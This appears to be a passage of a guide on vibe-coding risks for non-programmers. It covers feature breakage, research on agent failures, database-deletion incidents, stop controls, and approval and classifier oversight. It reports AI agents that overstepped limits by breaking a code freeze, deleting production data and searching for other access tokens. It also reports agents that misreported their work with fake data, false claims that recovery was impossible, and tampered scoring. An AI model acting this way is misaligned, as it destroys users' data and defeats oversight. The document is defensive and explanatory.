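Some defaults are much simpler to change. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with tools from Lovable, Replit and two other companies. About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. If those tools had made apps private by default, an employee who forgot about the setting would have had an app that colleagues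 couldn't open, which is harmless and easy to notice.

Defaults like this also do not depend on an AI system making the right decision each time. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies and found that most proposed defences do depend on a model's judgement. A database that refuses every request unless a rule allows it will still refuse when the agent forgets to write the rule. The treasurer would then see an empty membership list and know that something was wrong. She or the agent could still fix it with a rule that allows every request, so the default alone would not make the app secure.

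The treasurer can herself type a wrong password, open the app's pages while logged out, and log in as an ordinary member to see what appears. These checks take a few minutes and would expose the missing password check described at the start of this section. They would have missed the flaw in Linkable, because Palmer found it in the requests behind the page.

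## How a builder loses track of a growing program

Checks like these go out of date. Each time the treasurer asks for another feature, the agent changes the program and may break something that worked when she tested it last week.

### A booking app over five requests

Suppose she next asks for an app that lets members book the club's courts. The agent stores each booking as a row in a database table. Over a few weeks, she makes five requests.

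| Request | What the agent does | What the treasurer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Let members book a court for an hour | Creates the table, and a page that shows an hour as taken if the table has a row for it | Bookings work |
| 2. Let members cancel | Keeps the row but labels it "cancelled", and makes the page ignore rows with that label | The hour becomes free again |
| 3. Charge £5 for cancelling less than 24 hours ahead | Adds a monthly list of charges, which searches the table for late cancellations | The right members appear on the list |
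| 4. Allow each member two bookings a week | Counts the member's rows for that week, including cancelled ones | The app refuses a third booking |
| 5. Tom has only one booking this week but can't make another, so fix it | Deletes every cancelled row, and makes future cancellations delete theirs | Tom can book |

The last change solves Tom's problem but also removes the late-cancellation charges, because the monthly list is built from cancelled rows, and there are no longer any. No error message appears, and the empty list looks the same as it would in a month when nobody cancelled late.

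When she does notice, she can tell the agent only that the charges have disappeared. That description points to the charges page, whose code has not changed since the third request. The agent made the original mistake in the fourth request, when it should have left cancelled rows out of the count. Correcting that one condition would have helped Tom without changing anything else.

The number of possible clashes between features grows faster than the number of features. An app with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, so an app with four has six pairs and one with 20 has 190. Most pairs of features will never affect each other, but a builder who doesn't read code can't tell which ones might.

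*Position* (2025), a paper that proposes automatic checking for vibe-coded programs, calls parts like the charges list "undeclared consumers", a term from earlier work on machine-learning systems. These parts silently depend on behaviour that somebody later changes. The paper argues that vibe coding makes such problems worse because changes come quickly, the builder sees little of how the parts connect, and a person working alone has no colleagues to review the changes.

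### Thirty-one error messages in a row

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, saw similar trouble when it built more than 15 applications with five coding tools in November 2025. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) reports that agents made more mistakes as the number of files grew. They edited the wrong component, changed some parts but forgot others, and copied code instead of reusing it. In one example, two functions (named pieces of code that each do a job) had separate copies of the instructions for connecting to an outside service, so anyone changing the access key would have to update both.

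DAPLab attributes much of the difficulty to a gap between users, who describe what they see, and agents, which work on the code. Its account describes how applications break as they grow but gives no failure rates for applications of different sizes.

For *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (2025), Chou, Jiang and colleagues analysed 20 YouTube videos about vibe coding, including seven recorded building sessions with about 16 hours of footage and 254 prompts. One person, V5, who was not a professional programmer, spent nearly five hours on a web application without opening a file. More than half of V5's 79 prompts contained copied error messages. At one point V5 sent 31 prompts in a row, over an hour, that contained only error messages. V5 envied senior developers, who would know what "kwargs" (a Python term) meant in an error message.

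Chou and colleagues call repeating a request without adding information "rolling the dice". If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 31 failures in a row would have only about a 4% chance of happening (0.9³¹). Some of V5's prompts may have fixed one error and uncovered the next, so not all 31 were necessarily failures. But V5 complained of getting the same errors, and in Mehta's repeated trials an agent often misread a problem the same way each time. Adding new information would probably have helped V5 more than repeating the request.

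Supplying it takes some idea of the cause. V5 ran into a race condition, in which two operations interfere with each other because they happen at almost the same time, such as two members booking the same court. V5 suggested adding delays before the program saved its data. Delays only make a clash less likely. A lock would prevent it by making one operation wait for the other to finish.

Nearly 40% of V5's prompts were rolls of the dice, as were nearly 40% of V4's, although V4 was a professional programmer. V4 was making a 3D game, knew little about the software behind such games and never read the code. After one request for new features, V4 told the agent it had just made the game worse. V7 was not a professional programmer but repeated requests much less often. V7 was building a familiar kind of app and knew how its files fitted together. Among these few people, knowing the project seems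 to have mattered more than having a programming job.

Seven recordings are too few to establish that. Chou and colleagues also used the share of repeated prompts to decide who relied heavily on AI, so their finding that heavy users repeat prompts more is partly true by definition.

### Old mistakes and new breakages

In the booking app, a repair broke something that had worked. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that growing programs more often go wrong in another way. The researchers gave ten coding agents 73 tasks taken from the histories of real software projects. Each task developed one feature in two to ten stages. The agents received one stage at a time and built on their own earlier code, without being told whether the previous stage had worked.

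On hidden tests, the agents got the first stage right 62.7% of the time, but the complete feature worked in only 28.5% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%. On tasks with five or more stages, 1.5% of runs succeeded.

Most of the damage came from mistakes that the agents carried from one stage to the next. The new behaviour requested in a stage worked 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had passed, but only 22.6% of the time when it had failed. Task difficulty explains little of this difference, because the gap was almost as wide when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

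By contrast, when the new behaviour had worked at every stage, later changes broke it in only 7.3% of runs. So the booking app's typical mistake is like the one in the fourth request. The count was wrong from the start but looked right until a member cancelled.

The agents' own tests were a poor way to detect errors. Stages that ended with those tests passing were correct 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for all stages. When the last test failed, the agent said in 321 of 367 cases that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it. The agent had checked by running the same test on the earlier code in only 23 of those 321 cases.

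The treasurer, unlike the silent user in this experiment, can say when something is wrong. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that helps, using 12 models and 61 tasks. The models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they got every requirement at the start and 51.6% when they got the requirements one step at a time. When they also received reports of failures, they completed 64.1%. This supports asking for one thing at a time, as the professional developers did, and reporting what fails.

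But only 15.4% of the stages that were wrong at first became completely correct within two rounds of reports. Even when the agent fixed the reported requirement, another still failed in 20.9% of cases. The reports came from automatic tests, so they were probably more exact than a complaint like "the charges have disappeared".

Feng and colleagues also found that 11.4% of requirements that had once worked failed a later check. This is higher than the 7.3% in *FeatureArc*, perhaps because the 11.4% figure includes programs that already had other faults. In three-quarters of the unsuccessful runs, the agent had either not tested what the user would do or tested a substitute for it. For example, a new internal calculation could pass its test while the live program kept using the old one.

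Both sets of tasks came from professional software projects, which are larger than a club's booking app. *FlowCheck* (2026) tested simpler applications, including a shopping site and an image gallery. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each built four applications, then added a feature, reorganised the code and changed a feature. The study found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and at least one from every system.

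### What repeated requests do to the code

A program can pass its tests and still become harder to change. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured this by having agents write 36 programs and extend each one several times. They scored each function by multiplying the number of separate paths through it by the square root of its length in lines. Their measure, "structural erosion", is the share of the total score that comes from functions with more than ten paths.

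For example, a program might have one function with 12 paths and 100 lines, which scores 120 (12 × √100), and four functions with three paths and 25 lines each, which score 15 apiece. The large function has 120 of the 180 total points, so erosion is 67%. A high figure means much of the decision logic is in a few complicated functions, where any change could affect many other parts of the program.

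Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the share of duplicated or needlessly wordy code rose in 75.5%. The average cost of a request more than doubled between the first and the last, so a builder who pays by usage might notice the growing complexity through a higher bill. Telling the agents to write clean code made the first version tidier but did not slow the decline. The agents' code had about twice as much erosion as the code in 473 open-source projects, though the comparison is rough because the projects were doing different jobs. Newer models have also overtaken the ones in the study.

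*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied the use of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, in real projects over several months. It matched 806 open-source GitHub projects that had added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It then compared how much each group changed over time, so a trend that affected all projects, such as a quiet summer, would cancel out.

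In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. The gain disappeared after two months. Complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by about 42% and stayed up. Warnings from an automatic scanner about possible bugs, security problems and hard-to-maintain code rose by about 30% and also stayed up.

Much of the increase in warnings reflected the larger amount of code. But complexity was about 9% higher even after He and colleagues accounted for the growth in code. They estimate that rising complexity slows later work, but that complexity would have had to triple to cancel the gain in speed. They suspect that some developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

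The settings file shows that somebody tried Cursor but not how much they used it, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. Most of the people involved could also read code. If complexity builds up in projects like these, it could build up at least as easily where nobody reads the code, though the study did not test that.

Code with higher complexity scores is not always harder for people to work with. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java application with AI and others without it. New participants, assigned at random, then extended the resulting code without AI. Borg and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI-assisted code and the rest in how long this took or in the quality of what the new participants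 wrote.

That is reassuring about AI-assisted code in general, but the experiment took place in late 2024, mostly before coding agents. It also covered only one round of additions, made by people who could judge the AI's output. In their review, Siddeeq and colleagues found far fewer reports of long-term results than short-term ones, and could not tell whether vibe coding improves or harms long-term results on balance.

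### What people learn from code they did not write

Even a tidy program is hard to direct if the builder doesn't know how it works. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin report a randomised trial that tested whether people learn less when an AI helps them write code. The 52 participants were software engineers, most of them junior, who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

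Participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other had none. Both then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used. The AI group averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

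Anthropic's summary of the trial suggests a reason. People without AI ran into more errors, including some caused by misunderstanding Trio, and had to solve them. Builders who wrote code by hand could not avoid this kind of difficulty.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four participants who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz. Four who kept asking it to check or fix their code, rather like V5, averaged 24% and were the slowest, at 31 minutes. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. The groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the most curious may simply have learned more.

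*AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 learners to three kinds of AI help. The learners who gained the most had to write, run and debug code themselves, with an AI that would not give complete solutions. A second group had the same restriction but no place to run code, and gained less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds the same general pattern in earlier experiments. AI often improves people's work while they have it but leaves their later unaided performance flat or worse, depending on how they use it. The paper does not present this as proof that AI is eroding skills at scale.

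This evidence does not directly show what a non-expert builder loses. The treasurer never meant to learn Python, so she has no programming skill to lose. The quiz also tested general ideas behind Trio soon after the task, not whether people could remember months later where their own program stored its cancelled bookings. Still, the trial suggests that asking for working code teaches people little about it, even when they have the background to understand it, and the treasurer has much less of that background.

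### Letting the agent keep track

Perhaps she doesn't need to know where the bookings are, because the agent can look. It can read the whole program in seconds, explain it in plain English, write documentation and rewrite tangled parts. Before the fifth request, she could have asked it which features used cancelled bookings, and it might well have mentioned the charges. She didn't need to know how to program to ask that, but she would have had to suspect that cancellations were involved.

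The *FeatureArc* results give some support to this reply. Agents noticed an earlier error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Finding the error was harder, and a builder can help by keeping a list of the club's rules, with an example of each, and trying every example again after a change. An agent can turn the same list into automatic tests. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) examined 335 GitHub projects that their creators described as vibe-coded and found that a growing share include tests.

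In another sign of progress, an Anthropic study found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. If builders were steadily losing control of their programs, one might expect that share to rise.

Part of the fall in fixing came from a change in the mix of work. Over the same months, operating software grew from 14% to 21% of sessions, and data analysis and writing together grew from about 10% to 20%. Among the remaining sessions, fixing fell from about 43% (33 out of every 76) to 32% (19 out of every 59). If it had stayed at 43%, it would have made up about 26% of all sessions in April. By this rough estimate, the new mix accounts for about half of the drop.

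The other half could mean that the agents wrote better code, which would fit the rise in success rates over the period. It could also mean that they got better at fixing bugs, so that a bug that once took three sessions might now take one. Mistakes that an agent corrects while building a feature don't add to the count, because Anthropic classified each session by its main purpose. Either change would help the treasurer, but only the first would mean that her program started with fewer faults.

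Some repair work may also have moved to sessions that run automatically with nobody typing, which the figures exclude and which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's use. The drop from 33% to 19% is in the share of sessions spent on fixing, so the number of fixing sessions could have stayed the same if total sessions grew by about 74%.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, also points to improvement. It counted how often developers visibly objected to something an agent had done, and found that the overall rate was falling. Yet in 91% of cases with a visible resolution, the user had to correct the agent explicitly. Both this count and Anthropic's depend on somebody noticing a problem. The booking app's empty list of charges would appear in neither count until someone at the club wondered why there had been no late-cancellation charges for months.

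## When a coding agent must be stopped, and whether the person can stop it

The tennis club could lose months of late-cancellation charges before anyone noticed. An agent with access to live data can do much more damage in seconds, and the builder may have no way to stop it in time. In the best-known example, from July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's database after he had told it not to change anything.

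### Nine days with Replit's agent

The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype on Replit in a few hours, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). By 17 July he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood.

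He was building an app for the SaaStr community, with records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. At some point he declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing until he allowed it. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes the rule, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", from a file of instructions for the agent.

On 18 July Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Then he returned to the app and found the database empty. The agent had wiped it by running a "database push", normally a routine way to make a database match the code. When he asked why, the agent replied that it had "panicked" after its database searches found nothing, and that it had violated his instructions.

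It also told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and reported on 19 July that it had worked. The next day he tried another freeze, which he says the agent broke within seconds.

### What Replit confirmed and what it changed

Most of this account comes from Lemkin. The Stack points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot check how he worded the freeze or what he asked for just before the deletion. He also says he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr links these warnings to the freeze, but in The Register's report, his remark about them comes after a description of 4,000 fictional people the agent had added to a database.

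Fortune quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirming that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", which he called unacceptable. He also confirmed that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. He did not confirm why the agent ran the command. The word "panicked" is weak evidence of the reason, because a model generated it afterwards in answer to a question, and the same agent was wrong about the rollback.

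Accounts also differ on whether the database was live. SaaStr describes its contents as live business data, but Digital IT News' *A Vibe-coding Experiment Gone Wrong* reports Lemkin saying that the app was full of data but not live, and that he lost little more than 100 hours of work. The harm was probably smaller than the headlines suggested, but the same set-up would have been just as dangerous for an app with paying customers.

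Lemkin could have learned sooner that a rollback also reversed database changes, because Replit's introductory documentation said so, although the agent had no access to it. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

Replit responded within days. It began giving each app separate databases for development and production, with the agent restricted to the development one by default. It extended its checkpoints to cover the database and gave the agent access to the documentation. It also started work on a planning mode, in which users can discuss a project without the agent changing anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze, presumably because the agent can make changes again as soon as the user leaves it.

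Fortune calls Lemkin a software engineer, while TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* calls him a venture-capital investor. He knew the software business well, but he was working without a developer and had not realised that his preview and his published app shared one database. The treasurer could easily make the same mistake, since the two look separate on screen.

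### Similar losses in 2026

In the best-documented case of 2026, the user was not a beginner. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. In April he was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them.

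Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation. It kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, so deleting the volume destroyed both. The agent had been working in a test environment, but it used an access token (a digital key) with permissions broad enough to reach production.

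Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data, but later recovered it and extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before deleting anything permanently.

The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a similar loss in March. Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club and AI Shipping Labs, was using Claude Code during a server migration when the agent deleted production systems and their backups. It did so by running commands in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases from a written description.

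These cases suggest that technical experience gives little protection when an agent can delete both the data and the backups. They cannot show how often non-experts lose data, because Crane runs a software company and Grigorev was using a professional tool. Crane traced the loss to an over-powerful token, which a non-expert would probably find harder to do.

### Why a written instruction is not an enforced limit

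Lemkin's freeze was text that the agent received along with his other requests, the code and any error messages. The model uses all of this to choose its next action. An instruction such as "change nothing" makes a change less likely but cannot block one, even if the user writes it in capitals or repeats it eleven times. Crane says that after the deletion his agent listed the specific safety rules it had broken, so giving it those rules had not been enough to prevent the deletion.

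An agent can break a rule without bad intentions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared database for a test copy. It may follow malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page it reads. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said at the time that it did not see this in practice. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

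An enforced limit works differently, because a system outside the model refuses the action. In many databases, the owner could give the agent its own account and set its permissions with a line like this:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON payments TO club_agent;
```

If the agent's database account only has permission to read the club's payments and add new ones, the database will reject any command to change or delete them, no matter how the agent interpreted the treasurer's request.

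The limit works only if the agent cannot use a more powerful account. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent got a login error and started searching settings files for other access tokens. The PocketOS case shows what can happen when an agent has a token that gives it access to everything.

### Setting limits before work starts

The treasurer probably could not write that line herself, but she can choose a service that sets such limits and check that they are on.

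Separating test data from live data would have prevented the deletion Lemkin described. The agent could have worked on a copy filled with invented member records, which would only need to be recreated if the agent wiped it. The separation does not help when the person publishes a faulty change, because that change runs on the real records. The agent's access to live data therefore needs its own restrictions.

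Tight permissions can block useful work. An agent that cannot change payments also cannot correct one that the treasurer typed wrongly. She will see the refusal as a fault and may be tempted to fix it by giving the agent full access. It is better to allow that one correction and then restore the limit.

Some services also ask for approval before each action. Asking is most useful before actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing a customer, and those seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents that use Anthropic's models and judged only 0.8% of them to be irreversible. A service that asked only about irreversible actions would interrupt people far less, though it might misjudge which actions those are.

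Spending limits protect against another kind of loss, a large bill. Three and a half days into his project, Lemkin had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he expected to reach $8,000 a month. He wrote that he wasn't "even mad about it". A cap that pauses the agent at a set amount works even when a builder is enjoying herself too much to check her spending. It also ends a long series of failed repairs, like V5's 31 error messages in a row.

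Rollback limits damage only if the saved copy survives. PocketOS kept its backups where the same command would delete them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar case from October 2026. An agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish competition show, and the backup failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the season again. The broadcaster attributed the loss to "the human factor" rather than AI.

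The treasurer can download the membership list every week and keep it somewhere the agent can't reach. She should also practise restoring it into a test copy of the app, since an untested backup may not work. Even a good rollback loses recent work, such as three days of bookings if she goes back to Monday's copy on Thursday, and it cannot recall a sent email or addresses that a stranger has already downloaded.

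A stop control has to work even if the agent doesn't respond to instructions. If the treasurer types "stop" in the chat, she is sending another instruction, which the agent may not read until it finishes its current step. A stop button that ends the program running the agent is better. Cancelling the agent's access token also blocks further requests to the database, even if the agent is still running on someone else's computer.

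A stop button would not have saved PocketOS, because nobody can read, understand and react to a deletion in nine seconds. Fadilpašić (September 2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a user who took ten seconds to press stop would have lost more than 4,000 files. A stop button is more useful against slower problems, such as a series of bad repairs, but preventing fast ones requires limiting the agent's permissions and keeping data separate.

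### Microsoft's emergency brake

Microsoft has addressed both how a model responds to being stopped and how people can stop it regardless. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the company released a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. A revised version is due to guide model development from 2027. According to a September 2026 report in THE Journal, the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

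A month later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in a post that companies should assume any advanced model they use may be compromised. He called for an "emergency brake" that would let an authorised person "pause or shut down a model mid-task". Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) notes that the post followed several incidents in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models acted in unintended ways.

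According to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026), Nadella reasons that companies cannot trace a model's behaviour to its training data or its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). He compares a model to a powerful employee, who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control without being malicious. Companies limit what such employees can access and record what they do, and he wants them to do the same for models, using controls outside the model.

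This is also a good reason not to rely on the draft code alone. A model trained to accept shutdown is safer than one that isn't, but if its behaviour can't be traced or guaranteed, the brake has to work even when the training has failed. Nadella was writing for companies, which have staff to build such controls and watch for trouble. The treasurer is the authorised person for her club, but she can use a brake only if the service has built one and she notices that she needs it.

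### A rule for deciding when to stop

Stopping has a cost too. If the agent had to wait for the treasurer before every action, she would get little done. A simple rule, offered here as an illustration, compares that cost with the harm that stopping might prevent. It requires a stop when

*p*(1 − *d*)*L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the next action is harmful, *d* is the chance that somebody will catch the harm and reverse it, *L* is the loss if nobody does, and *c* is the cost of stopping to check.

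Suppose *p* is 0.001, *L* is $50,000 and *c* is $5. Without backups, *d* is zero and the expected loss is 0.001 × $50,000 = $50, which is more than the $5 cost of stopping, so the agent should stop. With good backups and a 95% chance of catching and reversing the harm, the expected loss falls to $2.50, and stopping costs more than it saves. The expected loss equals the cost of stopping when *d* is 90%.

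The table shows the expected loss from one action for different values of *p* and *d*, with the same $50,000 at stake. The rule requires a stop wherever the expected loss is above $5.

| Chance of harm (*p*) | No backups (*d* = 0) | *d* = 0.90 | *d* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 | $5 | $2.50 |
| 1 in 100 | $500 | $50 | $25 |

A non-expert will struggle to estimate *p*. It depends on what the agent is about to do and what its account allows, and the treasurer cannot judge either from a command she doesn't understand. Experience can also mislead her. If one action in a thousand is harmful, she still has about a 61% chance of seeing 500 actions in a row without any harm (0.999⁵⁰⁰). She would need to see about 3,000 in a row without harm to be 95% confident that the risk was below one in a thousand, and that estimate would not apply to a different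 kind of action, such as a first attempt to reorganise the live database.

People can misjudge *d* in either direction. The agent's message led Lemkin to think he could not recover his data when he could. Crane had backups, which would normally suggest a high *d*, but they were on the same volume as the data. A practice restore would give the treasurer a better estimate than the agent's assurances or a settings page that shows backups are on. *d* also depends on the type of harm. It may be high for a deleted record, but it is close to zero for leaked addresses, however many backups she has.

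She doesn't need exact numbers to use the rule. If an action can reach real members' data and she has never restored a backup, she should treat *d* as zero and stop the agent. If the action can only change the colours in a test copy, the possible loss is small enough that she can let the agent carry on.

### Approving without reading

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience with it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

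Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in when necessary, but The Decoder says they don't intervene much more often. Their interruption rate rises by only four percentage points, and people who have stopped approving actions one by one have fewer other ways to object. Interruptions also don't show whether anyone caught a dangerous action in time.

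The experienced users were probably unlike the treasurer. The study tracked people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five sessions a day. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which the treasurer could notice without technical knowledge.

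Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. These stops help someone who does not know when to step in, though Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the agent went ahead when it should have asked.

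One weakness of asking people to approve each action is that they approve nearly all of them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests for permission. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

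An experiment in the August article provides stronger evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, each tester saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% refused after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They were also working on an invented project, and people may take more care with their own. Even so, they were professional testers and the command was clearly dangerous. The treasurer would care more about her members' data, but she might not recognise a dangerous command even if she read all of it.

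These results also affect the stopping rule, which assumes that a stop prevents the harm. If a stop only means asking someone to approve a request, its value has to be multiplied by the chance that they refuse a harmful request. In the example without backups, a stop was worth $50. At a 13.6% refusal rate it is worth $6.80, and at 5% it is worth $2.50, which is less than the $5 it costs.

Anthropic's answer is "auto mode", in which a separate AI check allows or blocks actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

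Anthropic had a product decision to defend, and the check did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. It usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to, for example because they had asked the agent to "clean up". A vague request from the treasurer, such as "tidy up the old members", could have the same effect. She would do better to say exactly which records the agent may remove and which it must keep.

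Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. The treasurer will find this hard if she sees only commands, but she may find it easier to judge a plan in plain English, such as "Delete 43 members who left before 2024, including their payment history." Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of its requests for permission. They probably rejected some plans because of preferences rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that people do engage with plans.

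### Signs that a builder can see

Some warning signs need no knowledge of code.

| Sign | Why to stop |
|---|---|
| The same repair fails three times | The agent may be misreading the problem, and its next attempt may be more drastic |
| Records or features change, appear or vanish without a request | The agent is working outside the task, or inventing data to make the app look right |
| The agent asks for a password, an access token or wider permissions | A mistake could now reach much further |
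| The agent proposes to skip a check that failed | The check may have found a real danger |
| The next step touches real members' data | A mistake could harm people, and a rollback may not undo it |

The limit of three repairs is a rule of thumb. The treasurer can also check requests for permission for words such as "delete", "drop", "reset", "force" and "production", and ask what they refer to before she agrees. None of these signs proves that something is wrong, since an agent may need wider access for a good reason.

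Lemkin had at least one of them, since he had complained about fake data and fake reports before he found that the database was gone. The timing isn't clear, so stopping the agent at the first fake record might not have prevented the deletion, but it would have given him a reason to make a separate copy of his data.

If the treasurer does see a sign, she should use the stop button and cancel the agent's access before asking it anything. An agent that has just deleted the payment records may do more damage while trying to restore them, for instance by overwriting the only remaining copy. She should then look up the recovery instructions herself and contact the service's support staff. If they tell her the data is gone, it is worth asking again, as the PocketOS case shows.

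## Who or what can review the work

Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data, and he found out only by trying. The treasurer also needs ways to check an agent's work without relying on the agent's account of it. She could pay a programmer to read the code, ask another AI system to review it, test the app against answers she worked out herself, or ask for a mathematical proof that the code follows the club's rules.

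| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it catches best | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The code, and an explanation of the club's rules | Faults, with advice on repairs | Weak logins, missing database rules, tangled code | Club rules that nobody mentioned | Hours of skilled work, again after each big change |
| Another AI system | The code and the rules | A list of possible faults | Slips and familiar kinds of flaw | Misreadings it shares with the first AI | Little money, but time spent on false alarms |
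| Worked examples | Invented members and the right answers for them | A match or a mismatch | Wrong fees and other visible results | Cases nobody tried, and leaks behind the page | A few evenings of the treasurer's time |
| Proof | The code, and a specification in mathematical logic | A valid proof, or none | Any departure from the specification | Whatever the specification leaves out or gets wrong | Specialist work on the specification and proof |

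### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, shows why an agent's report of success needs an outside check. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 20 models each worked through 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. Cheating included tampering with the scoring program, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

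In one example, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Anyone who checked only the free space would have thought the job had gone well.

The percentages are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%. The scenarios presumably gave agents an opportunity to cheat, so the rates may not apply to a membership app. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

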